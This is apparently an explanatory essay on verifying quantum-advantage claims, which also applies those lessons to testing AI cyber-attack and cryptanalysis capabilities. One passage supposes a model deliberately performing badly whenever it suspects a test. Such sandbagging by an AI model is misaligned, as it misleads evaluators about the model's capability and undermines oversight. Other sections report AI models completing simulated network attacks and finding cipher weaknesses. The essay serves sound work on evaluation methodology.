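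*Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, the company Algorithmiq and several universities, studies how a disturbance spreads through a 56-qubit system. The researchers ran the system forwards, disturbed it, ran it back and measured how much of the original signal returned. With no disturbance, the ideal result is 1, so any shortfall measures the noise. They corrected for this noise by dividing their other results by the signal measured without a disturbance. For example, if the signal was 0.4 without a disturbance and 0.2 with one, the corrected result would be 0.5.

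This correction assumes that noise shrinks the signal by the same factor whether or not there is a disturbance. The team tested the assumption on the hard circuit itself under five noise settings, including a second processor, slower gates and artificially added noise. The raw signals varied by a factor of two, but the corrected answers fell within 0.03 of each other.

The answer could still be more than 0.03 from the truth, because a bias shared by all five settings would not make them disagree. On shallower circuits, where the team could compare with reliable classical results, the corrected values were slightly too high. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for the hardest case has no bound on its error. They also tested a method that does bound the error but needs more resources, and they tested it only on the shallower circuits.

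In *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), the cybersecurity consultant Marin Ivezic criticises IBM for presenting the three results as equivalent. He describes the first as an explicit claim of advantage with a fidelity bound, the second as a result that the tested classical methods could not reliably reproduce, and the third as a framework for deciding which answer to trust. He also quotes the physicist Jens Eisert's view that establishing quantum advantage means gradually building confidence.

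The criticism is fair, although Ivezic wrote before Manabe and colleagues published their simulation. The paper with the strongest evidence that its quantum computer had worked correctly also claimed that classical computers could not do the same job, and that claim was soon overturned. Good evidence that a quantum computer worked correctly does not show that classical computers cannot match it.

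### Attacks on simulated networks

AI testers face a similar problem because they can't let a model attack a real hospital or power company to see whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute instead builds simulated networks, often called cyber ranges. A complete attack on one of these ranges takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later saved version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. The later version also completed another range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

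These results show that the models could carry out long attacks on those networks. They are weaker evidence about real targets, because nobody was defending the ranges by watching for suspicious activity, disconnecting machines or resetting passwords. The success rate could be much lower against a well-defended company, but might be closer to the simulated rate against a small organisation that doesn't monitor its network.

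The number of attempts is also small. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and its success on the previously unsolved range is further evidence of that, but the results on the 32-step attack alone don't establish it.

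### What ten failures rule out

Small samples are most likely to mislead when a model never succeeds. Suppose that a model fails all ten attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

> *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

A model that fails ten times out of ten could still succeed up to about a quarter of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 5%, testers would need 59 consecutive failures, and for 1% they would need 299.

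The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the success rate stays the same. Its result applies only to that range and to the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers used. If the testers forgot to give the model a program it needs for the fourth step, all 299 attempts would fail, and they could correctly report that the success rate without that program is below 1%. An attacker who supplied the program might succeed half the time. More attempts reduce the statistical error but do not correct poor elicitation.

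### Independent routes to an AI estimate

AI testers could borrow some of the quantum methods. They could test each step of an attack separately and multiply the success rates, which is the closest equivalent to cutting a circuit into pieces. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. Small improvements in reliability at each step would therefore greatly increase the success rate of long attacks.

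Testers should check that calculation before relying on it, because a model can notice that a step has failed and retry it or find a way around it, and one difficult step may cause most of the failures. They could measure the steps separately, predict the success rate for the whole attack, and then run the attack to check the prediction. If such predictions were usually right, testers would have some basis for estimating the success rates of attacks too long or too dangerous to run in full.

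They could also add defences in stages, much as quantum teams add noise. A range might start with no monitoring, then gain automatic alarms, and finally a team of people trying to stop the attack. The drop in the success rate at each stage would give some idea of what to expect from better-defended networks. For a more direct comparison, a company could authorise a supervised test on part of its own network. Investigations of real attacks in which criminals used AI would also provide evidence, though they would miss successful attacks that nobody noticed.

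Agreement between these routes would be informative only if they could fail for different reasons. Three tests that use the same prompts and tools might all underestimate the model by a similar amount. If the model deliberately performs badly whenever it suspects a test, every simulated range could produce the same falsely reassuring result. It would help to have separate teams develop their own tools and to include evidence from ordinary use.

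Above all, AI testers lack a tested model of error. A quantum team can measure its gates, predict the fidelity of a larger circuit and check the prediction at sizes where an ordinary computer can still do the calculation. AI testers have no comparable formula for predicting a model's success on a real network from its success on a cyber range. The 7% to 65% interval for Mythos Preview covers only chance variation between attempts. The absence of defenders probably makes the result too high for well-defended targets, and imperfect elicitation makes it too low. Nobody knows how large either error is, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel.

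Testers could begin to measure these errors by publishing a prediction before each test on a new range and recording how far off it was. If their predictions typically missed by 20 percentage points, they should attach at least that much uncertainty to an estimate for a network they haven't tested. The true uncertainty would probably be larger, because real networks may differ from the ranges more than the ranges differ from each other.

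## Setting tasks whose answers are easy to check

Some tasks, unlike random circuit sampling, are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For a number hundreds of digits long, finding the primes can take thousands of years of processor time, while a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difference.

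LaRose calls factoring perhaps the most obvious candidate for a quantum advantage that is easy to verify. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor large numbers quickly, and nobody knows a comparably fast method for ordinary computers.

### Challenge and reply

Suppose a customer wants to test a quantum computer over the internet. The customer multiplies two secret primes and sends the product to the vendor. If the vendor returns the primes in time, it can factor numbers of that size. The customer doesn't need an error model or data about the machine's noise, and the vendor gains nothing by lying. But the customer has to make the number, because a vendor who made it could have started with the primes.

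Existing quantum computers make far too many errors to break real cryptography with Shor's algorithm. Hangleiter estimates that this would take billions of gates and a few thousand logical qubits, which are groups of physical qubits that work together to correct errors. In Quantinuum's 56-qubit experiment, two-qubit gates failed about 0.15% of the time. At that rate, a circuit of a billion gates would practically never run without a fault. The machines companies are now building may have 100 logical qubits and run up to a million operations.

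Cryptographers have also designed exchanges called proofs of quantumness, which demand less of the machine than factoring does. A well-known design works like this:

1. The checker creates a function in which every output comes from exactly two inputs. A secret key lets the checker find both, but nobody can feasibly do so without the key.
2. The device applies the function to a superposition of all the inputs, measures the output and reports it. Its qubits are then in a superposition of the two matching inputs.
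3. The checker picks one of two questions at random. One question asks for either of the two inputs. The other asks for a measurement result that must satisfy an equation involving both.
4. The checker uses the key to test the reply.

A quantum device can answer either question but not both, because answering one destroys the state it needs for the other. With an ordinary program, the owner could save its memory after step 2, ask one question, then restore the memory and ask the other. The two answers together would reveal information that nobody should be able to get without the key, so an ordinary program that reliably passed the test could be used to break the cryptography.

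Step 2 is the difficult one because the device has to compute a cryptographic function on a superposition with few errors, and the function must be large enough that ordinary computers cannot find the matching inputs. Experimenters have run small versions, but at those sizes an ordinary computer can break the function. Hangleiter's list of future milestones includes a quantum advantage that a classical checker can verify remotely.

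### Peaked circuits

In 2024, Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang proposed using peaked circuits to make answers easier to check. A peaked circuit looks random, but one output string, the peak, is far more likely than any other. The designer knows the peak in advance and can check an answer by comparing the two strings.

The company BlueQubit tried this at scale. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues, 2025) reported runs on Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2 processor, using circuits with up to 2,044 two-qubit gates and peak probabilities of about 10%. On a circuit with 1,917 gates, 17 of the 2,000 output strings were the peak. A perfect machine would have returned the peak about 200 times, while 2,000 random guesses would have had roughly one chance in 36 trillion of including it. The runs took less than two hours.

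BlueQubit's team then spent thousands of GPU hours trying to find the peaks with three classical methods. All three failed on circuits with more than about 700 gates. Extrapolating from the smaller circuits, the team estimated that the largest would take years on a machine the size of Frontier. For one method, the team's rough extrapolation was about 300 million hours for a 2,000-gate circuit.

The circuits were vulnerable because of how BlueQubit built them. The team first trained a short circuit, which was easy to simulate, to have a peak. To make it longer, they inserted a block of random gates followed by gates that undo them in reverse order. The block has no effect on the output, but a simulator has to work through all of it unless the canceling gates are identified. The team disguised the block by changing the gates' settings, replacing small groups of gates with different ones that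 did nearly the same thing, and swapping qubits around.

In *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026), IBM researchers Kremer and Dupuis found the peak of the 1,917-gate circuit in about 68 minutes on a single GPU. They started in the middle of the circuit and worked outwards in both directions, so that each gate met its opposite and the two mostly cancelled. BlueQubit had tried this too, but the swapped qubits had made the calculation grow uncontrollably. Kremer and Dupuis solved this by having their program try swapping neighbouring qubits whenever the calculation became too large, and keep the swaps that made it smaller. This gradually undid the disguise. The peak came up about 110 times in 1,000 samples from the simulation, so the classical result was also much cleaner than the quantum one.

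*Advantage trackers*, the Quantum Advantage Tracker's public list of such contests, reports that an IBM classical method took 38 seconds on another peaked circuit, while the quantum method took 633 seconds on an IBM quantum processor plus 197 seconds of ordinary computing.

BlueQubit's check correctly showed that H2 had found the right string, and the IBM simulation didn't change that. A checkable answer proves that someone solved the task, but not that the task was hard. The evidence for hardness was the failure of BlueQubit's own attacks, which mostly didn't exploit how the circuits were built.

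BlueQubit also had a theorem that deciding whether an arbitrary circuit has a peak is hard in the worst case, even for a quantum computer. But the theorem covers peaked circuits in general, and BlueQubit's were a special type. The team called the advantage "heuristic", did not claim to have proved that its own circuits were hard, and published them so that others could attack them.

Kremer and Dupuis think better disguises won't remove the basic weakness, because the peak depends on two halves of the circuit cancelling, and a simulator can exploit that cancellation. They concede that a modified design might slow the classical method enough for a quantum computer to outperform it in practice. Their method also fails on random circuits. They suggest building circuits whose peak comes from a problem already believed to be hard, as in Shor's algorithm. One proposal, Hidden Code Sampling, does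 this with error-correcting codes.

### The attack on HAWK

Many claims about what an AI model can do are easy to check in the same way. If a developer claims that a model has broken a cipher, someone can choose a secret key and see whether the attack recovers it. The task needs to be hard only if the developer also claims that the model matches leading experts.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard, and nobody had deployed it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger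 versions are still impractical to attack.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had been able to study the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, which employs one of the designers, also credits Claude with helping to find the attack.

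HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. That is better evidence of hardness than BlueQubit had for its circuits, because the reviewers were not the people claiming to have solved the problem. But nobody knows how many hours experts spent on this particular weakness, or whether a specialist with the same budget would have found it.

By Anthropic's account, the work divided up as follows:

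- *The model* reviewed the literature, did the mathematics, ran experiments, found the attack and wrote the code to test it. Several copies worked together. One rejected the key idea too early, and another pursued it.
- *The researcher* ran the project and gave occasional guidance, such as how the model should keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. This person knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics.
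- *The budget* was about 60 hours of running time and $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

Outsiders can run the published demonstration and confirm that HAWK is weaker than its designers thought, but that doesn't show who had the idea for the attack. For that, readers have to rely on a plausible and fairly detailed description from Anthropic, which sells the model.

A second result, published the same day, was much harder to check. It makes the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, so nobody can ever run it. Claude found it in about a week, using a researcher's software and a few prompts. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, though they were not cryptographers and specialists might have been quicker. Cryptography Engineering's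 *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, likewise contrasts subtle speedups with full attacks, which are easy to verify.

Claude also attacked a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, and this attack finishes in under an hour on a modern desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers spent less time studying it than the AES result, but Anthropic was much more confident in it because they could pick a random key and watch the attack recover it. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a result should therefore favor a modest attack that can be run in practice over a more impressive one that is only theoretical.

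### The RSA challenge numbers

Decades ago, RSA Laboratories published a list of large numbers and invited anyone to factor them. Three were factored in quick succession in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits). RSA-270 and RSA-896 followed. Anthropic's Stephen Weis wrote in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) that he had factored the 896-bit number "with Claude" on 19 September. The page prints both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. RSA Laboratories chose the number long before Claude existed, so Weis could not have started from the primes.

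The primes prove that someone factored the number, but they don't show what Claude contributed. Ivezic reports that Weis used idle GPUs. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks such records, the method was a version of the number field sieve adapted for GPUs, and the advance was in engineering, not mathematics. The number field sieve dates from around 1990.

The previous record, RSA-250, took about 2,700 years of processor time in 2020, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, RSA-896 is about 6.6 times harder, so it would take nearly 18,000 years of processor time on the same processors with the same software. Much of the progress since 2020 may therefore have come from access to many fast GPUs. Claude may also have contributed a lot by writing and tuning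 the code, but the result alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Measuring Claude's contribution would require an uplift study comparing engineers who use Claude with engineers who don't, all with the same GPUs. The result would be harder to check than the factoring of a number into two primes, which can be checked by multiplying them.

None of this puts real RSA keys at immediate risk. They are usually 2,048 bits long, which by the same formula makes them about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

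### Committing to a result without publishing it

Anthropic could publish the attack on HAWK because nobody used HAWK, but publishing a working attack on software that hospitals rely on would help criminals. In such cases, a hash commitment lets a developer keep a document private until it is safe to release, and then prove that it had the document on a particular date.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two files that give the same string. The developer uses it as follows:

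1. It writes down the finding and adds some random characters, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses.
2. It computes the hash and publishes it, ideally somewhere that an outsider will record the date.
3. It tells the people who maintain the software about the flaw and waits for them to fix it.
4. It publishes the original document. Anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the string from step 2.

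Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explained that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. They published hashes of 15 documents describing flaws or working exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

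The post acknowledges in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Until the developer reveals the document, a commitment is only a promise that could later embarrass the developer. It also can't prove that a model rather than a person wrote the document.

Another risk is selective disclosure, where a developer could commit to a hundred doubtful findings and reveal only the five that turned out to be real. Anthropic partly guards against this with a public ledger, which held 7,349 commitments on 2 November 2026. Withdrawn commitments stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once the maintainer has been told, and the name of the software after the disclosure period ends.

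The dates are weaker evidence than they look because they come from Anthropic's own records and, according to the dashboard itself, can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. A sceptic should instead use the first day an outsider saw the hash. Anthropic could settle the dates by sending each hash to an independent timestamping service.

The dashboard also shows that six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious findings first, and those may be more or less reliable than the others.

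### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but hasn't learned which is red.

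For computer programs, the proof uses mathematics instead of balls. The developer runs a public checking program on a secret input and produces a short proof that the program accepted the input. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the input.

Google used this method in March 2026 for a result on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that a quantum computer could break a 256-bit key with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit gates that take a lot of resources to run. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* confirms that the company withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) considered this reasonable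 in principle for a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

The proof supports only the claim about the size of the circuits. Google's conclusion that an early quantum computer might break a key in as little as nine minutes also depends on the speed and error rate of hardware that doesn't exist yet.

In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a pqc-forum thread from early April, Ivezic argued that Google's zero-knowledge proof was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review for this type of claim. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to show circuits better than Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company's researchers had exploited bugs in Google's code to get a false result accepted, and had no better circuits. Google fixed the bugs, and its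 scientific claims were unaffected. But the episode weakens Ivezic's argument somewhat, because a zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the program that checks the secret input, and people still have to review that program.

Keeping the circuits secret also delayed others only briefly. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had publicly reproduced and improved them by early June. Proving that something is possible gives rivals a reason to look for it, even when the proof reveals nothing else. Developers should consider this when deciding whether to announce a dangerous AI result.

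The method could work for some AI claims. A checking program could run a secret exploit against a copy of the target software and accept the claim only if the exploit takes control. The method could also work for some cryptographic weaknesses, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to, as long as a program can test the attack. It wouldn't work for a laboratory protocol, because no program can determine whether the protocol would produce a dangerous virus. A hash commitment could establish when the developer had the protocol, but experts would need to see it to judge it.

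### Chosen tasks and missing results

A developer usually picks the task, and may pick it after seeing which tasks the model can do. Suppose a company tests a model on 200 ciphers, the model breaks one, and the company announces the success. The claim is true and anyone can check it, but readers may wrongly conclude that the model could break most ciphers.

Costs can mislead in the same way. Carlini and colleagues report that the run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50. They add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The cost of the full search is the better guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

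To address both problems, an outsider should choose the targets, or draw them at random from a list that the developer published beforehand, and the developer should report every attempt and its cost. If a target's weakness is already public, the model may reproduce it from its training data, so Carlini and colleagues test for flaws that nobody had found before.

Easily checked answers don't help verify claims that a model lacks a capability. A factor proves that someone could factor a number, but nothing a developer sends can prove that its model is unable to. A hash commitment or a zero-knowledge proof could show that the developer ran a particular test and that the model failed it, which would stop the developer from changing the record later. But the model might still have failed because of poor elicitation.

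In Anthropic's work on AES, for example, Claude made no progress in the first runs and wrote in one message that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A tester who stopped there could have reported, honestly and with complete logs, that the model couldn't improve on the best attacks. Instead, the researcher told Claude that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude rewrote its instructions to search for new ideas, and it found the improved attack after a few more messages of encouragement, none of which contained any cryptography.

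## Running a public challenge and recording the verdict

Google's critics could test its 2019 claim because Google published the exact circuits it had run and the strings its processor had returned. Rivals could use the circuits to attempt the same task instead of a similar one, and anyone who managed to compute the ideal probabilities could use the strings to check the reported score. Those checks also helped Google, because outsiders could confirm its score. If Google had released only the score and its estimate of 10,000 years, critics could have argued that the estimate looked too high, but they could not have run the disputed circuit.

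The critics published their work too, mostly as preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Pan and Zhang posted their first simulation in March 2021 and a better one with a colleague that November, so later groups could build on those simulations instead of starting from Google's paper. Scientific American's *Controversial ‘Quantum Advantage’ Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave* describes how claims by Google, IBM and D-Wave were each followed by improved classical methods. D-Wave's critics worked from a preprint of its claim, so they could post a reply at about the time the claim appeared in a journal.

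### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

LaRose's review graded the claims and rebuttals up to March 2024, but a review soon goes out of date. On 12 November 2025, the software company Algorithmiq and IBM launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website that Algorithmiq called "a living record" of quantum and classical progress. BlueQubit and the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, were the other founding contributors. At the launch, IBM said that nobody had yet met its standard for quantum advantage.

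The project's home page, *Benchmarking quantum advantage*, sorts problems into three categories according to how someone could come to trust the answer:

- *Observable estimations* ask for the average value of a measured quantity, such as the magnetisation of a material. Trust comes from mathematically justified error bars.
- *Variational problems* ask for a state with the lowest possible energy. Any valid candidate gives an upper limit on the true minimum, so a lower energy is a better answer even if nobody knows the minimum.
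- *Classically verifiable problems* have answers that an ordinary computer can check quickly, as with peaked circuits.

Each problem also has a status. A problem is an active candidate while a quantum computer seems to challenge the leading classical methods, and becomes a superseded candidate when classical progress closes or reverses the gap. Baseline benchmarks are reference problems, including some where classical methods are the best available.

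*Submit your quantum advantage candidate*, the submission guide, requires contributors to name the problem, summarise the method and result in at least a page, and give the hardware and running time. Supporting evidence can include figures, a paper or code. Anyone who proposes a new problem must also supply the circuit, or the equations that define the system, and explain why the problem isn't trivial. Reviewers discuss each submission publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Before they accept an active candidate, they can ask for a test against another established classical method. In 2019, a reviewer with that power might have asked Google to consider a classical simulation that used the Summit supercomputer's disks.

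Old claims should stay visible. Quantum Advantage Pathways' *Submit Your Quantum Advantage Claim*, apparently an earlier version of the rules, told contributors to supersede earlier claims explicitly and never remove them. It also asked for enough data for reviewers to recompute the main results, and links to fixed versions of the code so that later edits could not change the evidence.

One of the Quantum Advantage Tracker's problems is a 49-qubit circuit with 1,296 gates. As in the experiment by Barron and colleagues, the task is to estimate how much of a signal survives a disturbance. Four kinds of entry are listed side by side:

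| Method | Hardware | Answer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum, three runs | Two IBM processors | 0.649, 0.657 and 0.662 | About 70 minutes each |
| Tensor network | One GPU | 0.882 | 28 minutes |
| Tensor network, rescaled | One GPU | 0.943 | 28 minutes |
| Single-path Monte Carlo, a classical method based on random sampling | An Apple M1 Max computer | 0.619 | 25 minutes |

Nobody knows the exact answer, so a reader who saw only the quantum and tensor-network results could not tell which was wrong. The Monte Carlo result is much closer to the quantum ones, which suggests that the tensor network was wrong, although Monte Carlo makes approximations too. The Monte Carlo calculation ran on a kind of computer that many people have at home and was faster than the quantum processor.

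The same table has a column for the upper and lower limits on each answer, and every cell in it reads "N/A". According to the page, validation in this category requires mathematically provable limits. The entries are useful for comparing methods, but they don't yet meet the Tracker's standard for trusting an answer.

IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a 2026 blog post, reports 30 submissions, with experiments on IBM and Quantinuum hardware. It lists researchers from Flatiron, BlueQubit, Algorithmiq, Caltech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, among others, as both submitters and reviewers. The lead on peaked circuits changed hands several times in about five months. In such a small field, the same organisations probably have to both submit and review, but the arrangement gives IBM, which sells quantum computers, a lot of influence over a list that covers its own products. The public discussion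 is a partial safeguard, and IBM's researchers have submitted classical methods that beat IBM's quantum runs.

Contributors can also publish the classical programs that failed to match their quantum results. The newsletter Quantum Pirates reported in August 2026 that Algorithmiq was releasing its best classical method for one of its own problems. Algorithmiq said nobody had matched its quantum result on that problem for eight months. A critic can then improve that program instead of first repeating Algorithmiq's work.

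The Tracker has no label for a claim that was wrong when someone made it. "Superseded" suits a sound comparison that a later algorithm overtook, but not an estimate that ignored hardware or methods already available. Readers need to know the difference to judge how reliable a team's next estimate will be.

### Q-CTRL's 3,000-fold speedup

On 6 May 2026, Q-CTRL (2026), which makes software for improving the performance of quantum computers, announced a 3,000-fold speedup on a materials science problem and called it evidence of practical quantum advantage. The company had run an IBM processor for 166 seconds to simulate electrons moving along a chain of 60 sites, with two qubits for each site. Its classical comparison took more than 160 hours on a cloud computer with 32 virtual processors. The comparison became unreliable for about the last eighth of the simulated period, so nobody could confirm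 the quantum results for that part.

In June, Rausch, Singh and colleagues cut the speedup to about 36-fold (*Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics*, 2026). They work mainly at Multiverse Computing, a company that develops tensor-network methods. Their program used the same general method as Q-CTRL's comparison, but it also used an extra symmetry of the problem and ran on a GPU, which cut the running time from 160 hours to about 100 minutes.

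The figure of 36 comes from a run about as precise as Q-CTRL's, and that run was also unreliable towards the end. A run that was accurate for the whole period took just over four hours on one GPU, which would make the quantum processor about 89 times faster. It agreed with the quantum results throughout, so Rausch and colleagues confirmed Q-CTRL's output while refuting most of its claimed speedup.

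Two months later, Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026) reported in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation...'* that the remaining lead was gone. By then Q-CTRL had reduced its figure to about 500. The Caltech researchers combined the tensor network along the chain instead of forwards in time, which needed much smaller arrays. They also reused intermediate results, because Q-CTRL had measured 7,260 quantities: the electron density at each of 120 positions and the correlations between all 7,140 pairs. They estimated that at most 120 GPUs could produce the full set in under 166 seconds, for about $30 of cloud computing.

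All their production runs used a single GPU, so the time for 120 GPUs appears to be a projection. At that rate, one GPU would need up to five and a half hours. Whether the quantum processor is still faster depends on how many GPUs the comparison allows, and Q-CTRL's announcement set no limit. The quantum time also leaves out the extra runs that Q-CTRL used to correct for errors. Including them raises it to 265 seconds, which still excludes other processing on ordinary computers.

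Q-CTRL's 3,000-fold figure was already much too high in May as a comparison with the best available classical method, because GPUs and the symmetry both existed when the company announced it. But Q-CTRL had said that it was comparing against "industry-standard classical software", and the figure may have been fair on that narrower reading. A public record should keep the original wording so that readers can see which comparison the company made.

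### D-Wave's magnet simulations

The dispute over D-Wave's claim is harder to record because critics have reproduced only parts of the experiment. In March 2025, D-Wave announced in *Beyond Classical* that its machine had simulated magnetic materials in minutes, and that a classical supercomputer would need nearly a million years.

The machine is a quantum annealer. It puts its qubits into a simple starting state and gradually changes the forces on them, instead of running a sequence of gates. In this experiment, the qubits represented the small magnets, or spins, in a spin glass, a material in which random couplings push neighbouring spins into conflicting arrangements. Each run lasted between 7 and 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In longer runs, correlations spread further through the material, which makes classical simulation harder.

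D-Wave's team checked small cases against reliable classical calculations. For larger cases, with up to 567 qubits, they checked whether certain averages changed with size and time as theory predicts. The estimate of a million years applied to the largest cases and to one method, matrix product states, which arranges the spins in a single line and is a poor fit for three-dimensional materials. The team also tried other classical methods, including neural networks.

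Two groups replied that month. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo of EPFL, a Swiss university, simulated spins arranged like the atoms in a diamond, with up to 128 qubits and only for the shortest runs. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025), Tindall, Mello and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute used tensor networks with the same layout as the materials. For each case, they used the same 20 random sets of couplings, error score and reference answers as D-Wave's team, so readers could compare the errors directly. Their error was lower than the annealer's on flat and diamond lattices and about the same on cubic lattices of up to 54 qubits.

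*Science* published an expanded version on 21 May 2026, which included diamond lattices with hundreds of qubits. The Simons Foundation, which runs Flatiron, announced it in *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026). Joseph Tindall had done many of the early calculations on a laptop. Bold claims attract skilled critics, at least when the critics can get the data. Tindall's colleague Miles Stoudenmire said they could have tested their tools on another problem, but thought, "Why not pick this one that has a big claim attached to it?"

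Five days later, D-Wave (2026) replied in a statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its result still stood. "A claim that strong requires reproducing the full scope of our demonstration," said its chief executive, Alan Baratz. The objections were mostly those that King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) had made a year earlier in a comment on Flatiron's preprint. Flatiron's team had not attempted:

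- the biclique lattice, in which every spin in one group interacts with every spin in another
- the largest three-dimensional cases on every lattice
- couplings restricted to +1 and −1, which make correlations spread faster
- quantities that depend on four spins at a time, instead of two
- runs as long as 40 nanoseconds

King and colleagues also pointed out that they had never claimed flat lattices were beyond classical computers. They called the new methods impressive and said the methods narrowed the range of problems for which D-Wave had an advantage. This position was more careful than that of either press release a year later.

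For some of these cases, D-Wave's side also had evidence that Flatiron's method would fail. Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, found that the method's results got worse in longer runs, especially with couplings of +1 and −1. They used the annealer as the reference where it was impractical to get a reliable classical answer. This is reasonable if you already trust the annealer on those problems, but its accuracy on them was part of what needed checking, as they partly acknowledged.

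Other researchers then worked through more of the list. In June 2026, *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026) addressed the biclique lattice, after D-Wave's supporters argued that this lattice alone was enough to preserve the claim. Dries Sels, who was also on Flatiron's team, replaced the quantum spins with ordinary rotating arrows that start in partly random directions, then averaged over many starts, a method that takes very little computing. He estimated the four-spin quantity for up to 64 qubits, and a simpler two-spin quantity for up to 256, in runs as long as D-Wave's longest. He obtained a growth rate of 5.96, where theory predicts 6.

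His method is approximate, and he could compare it with exact results only for up to 16 qubits. The two agreed closely in short and medium runs, but his results were off by a few per cent in long ones. He also left out the pairing of qubits in D-Wave's layout because he considered it a feature of the hardware, not the problem. He said adding it would be straightforward, but a strict referee would note that he had solved a slightly different problem.

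*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) covered all four main lattice types that September. Roeland Wiersema, now at Flatiron, had co-authored D-Wave's original paper. His errors were about as low as the annealer's for most of the cases small enough to have reliable reference answers, though he had trouble with larger cubic cases. On a 72-qubit biclique lattice, where no such reference existed, his answer differed from the annealer's by about 7.6%.

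Wiersema's simulations took hundreds of GPU hours, while the annealer needed seconds. The work in his program's slowest step grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of qubits, so going from 72 to 567 would multiply it by about 240,000. He concluded that the largest cases still required too much computation for his method, and he did not test couplings of +1 and −1. He published his code and data. He also thanked two outside researchers for finding a flaw in an earlier version, which shows that rebuttals need checking as much as claims do.

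| Part of D-Wave's experiment | Best classical result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
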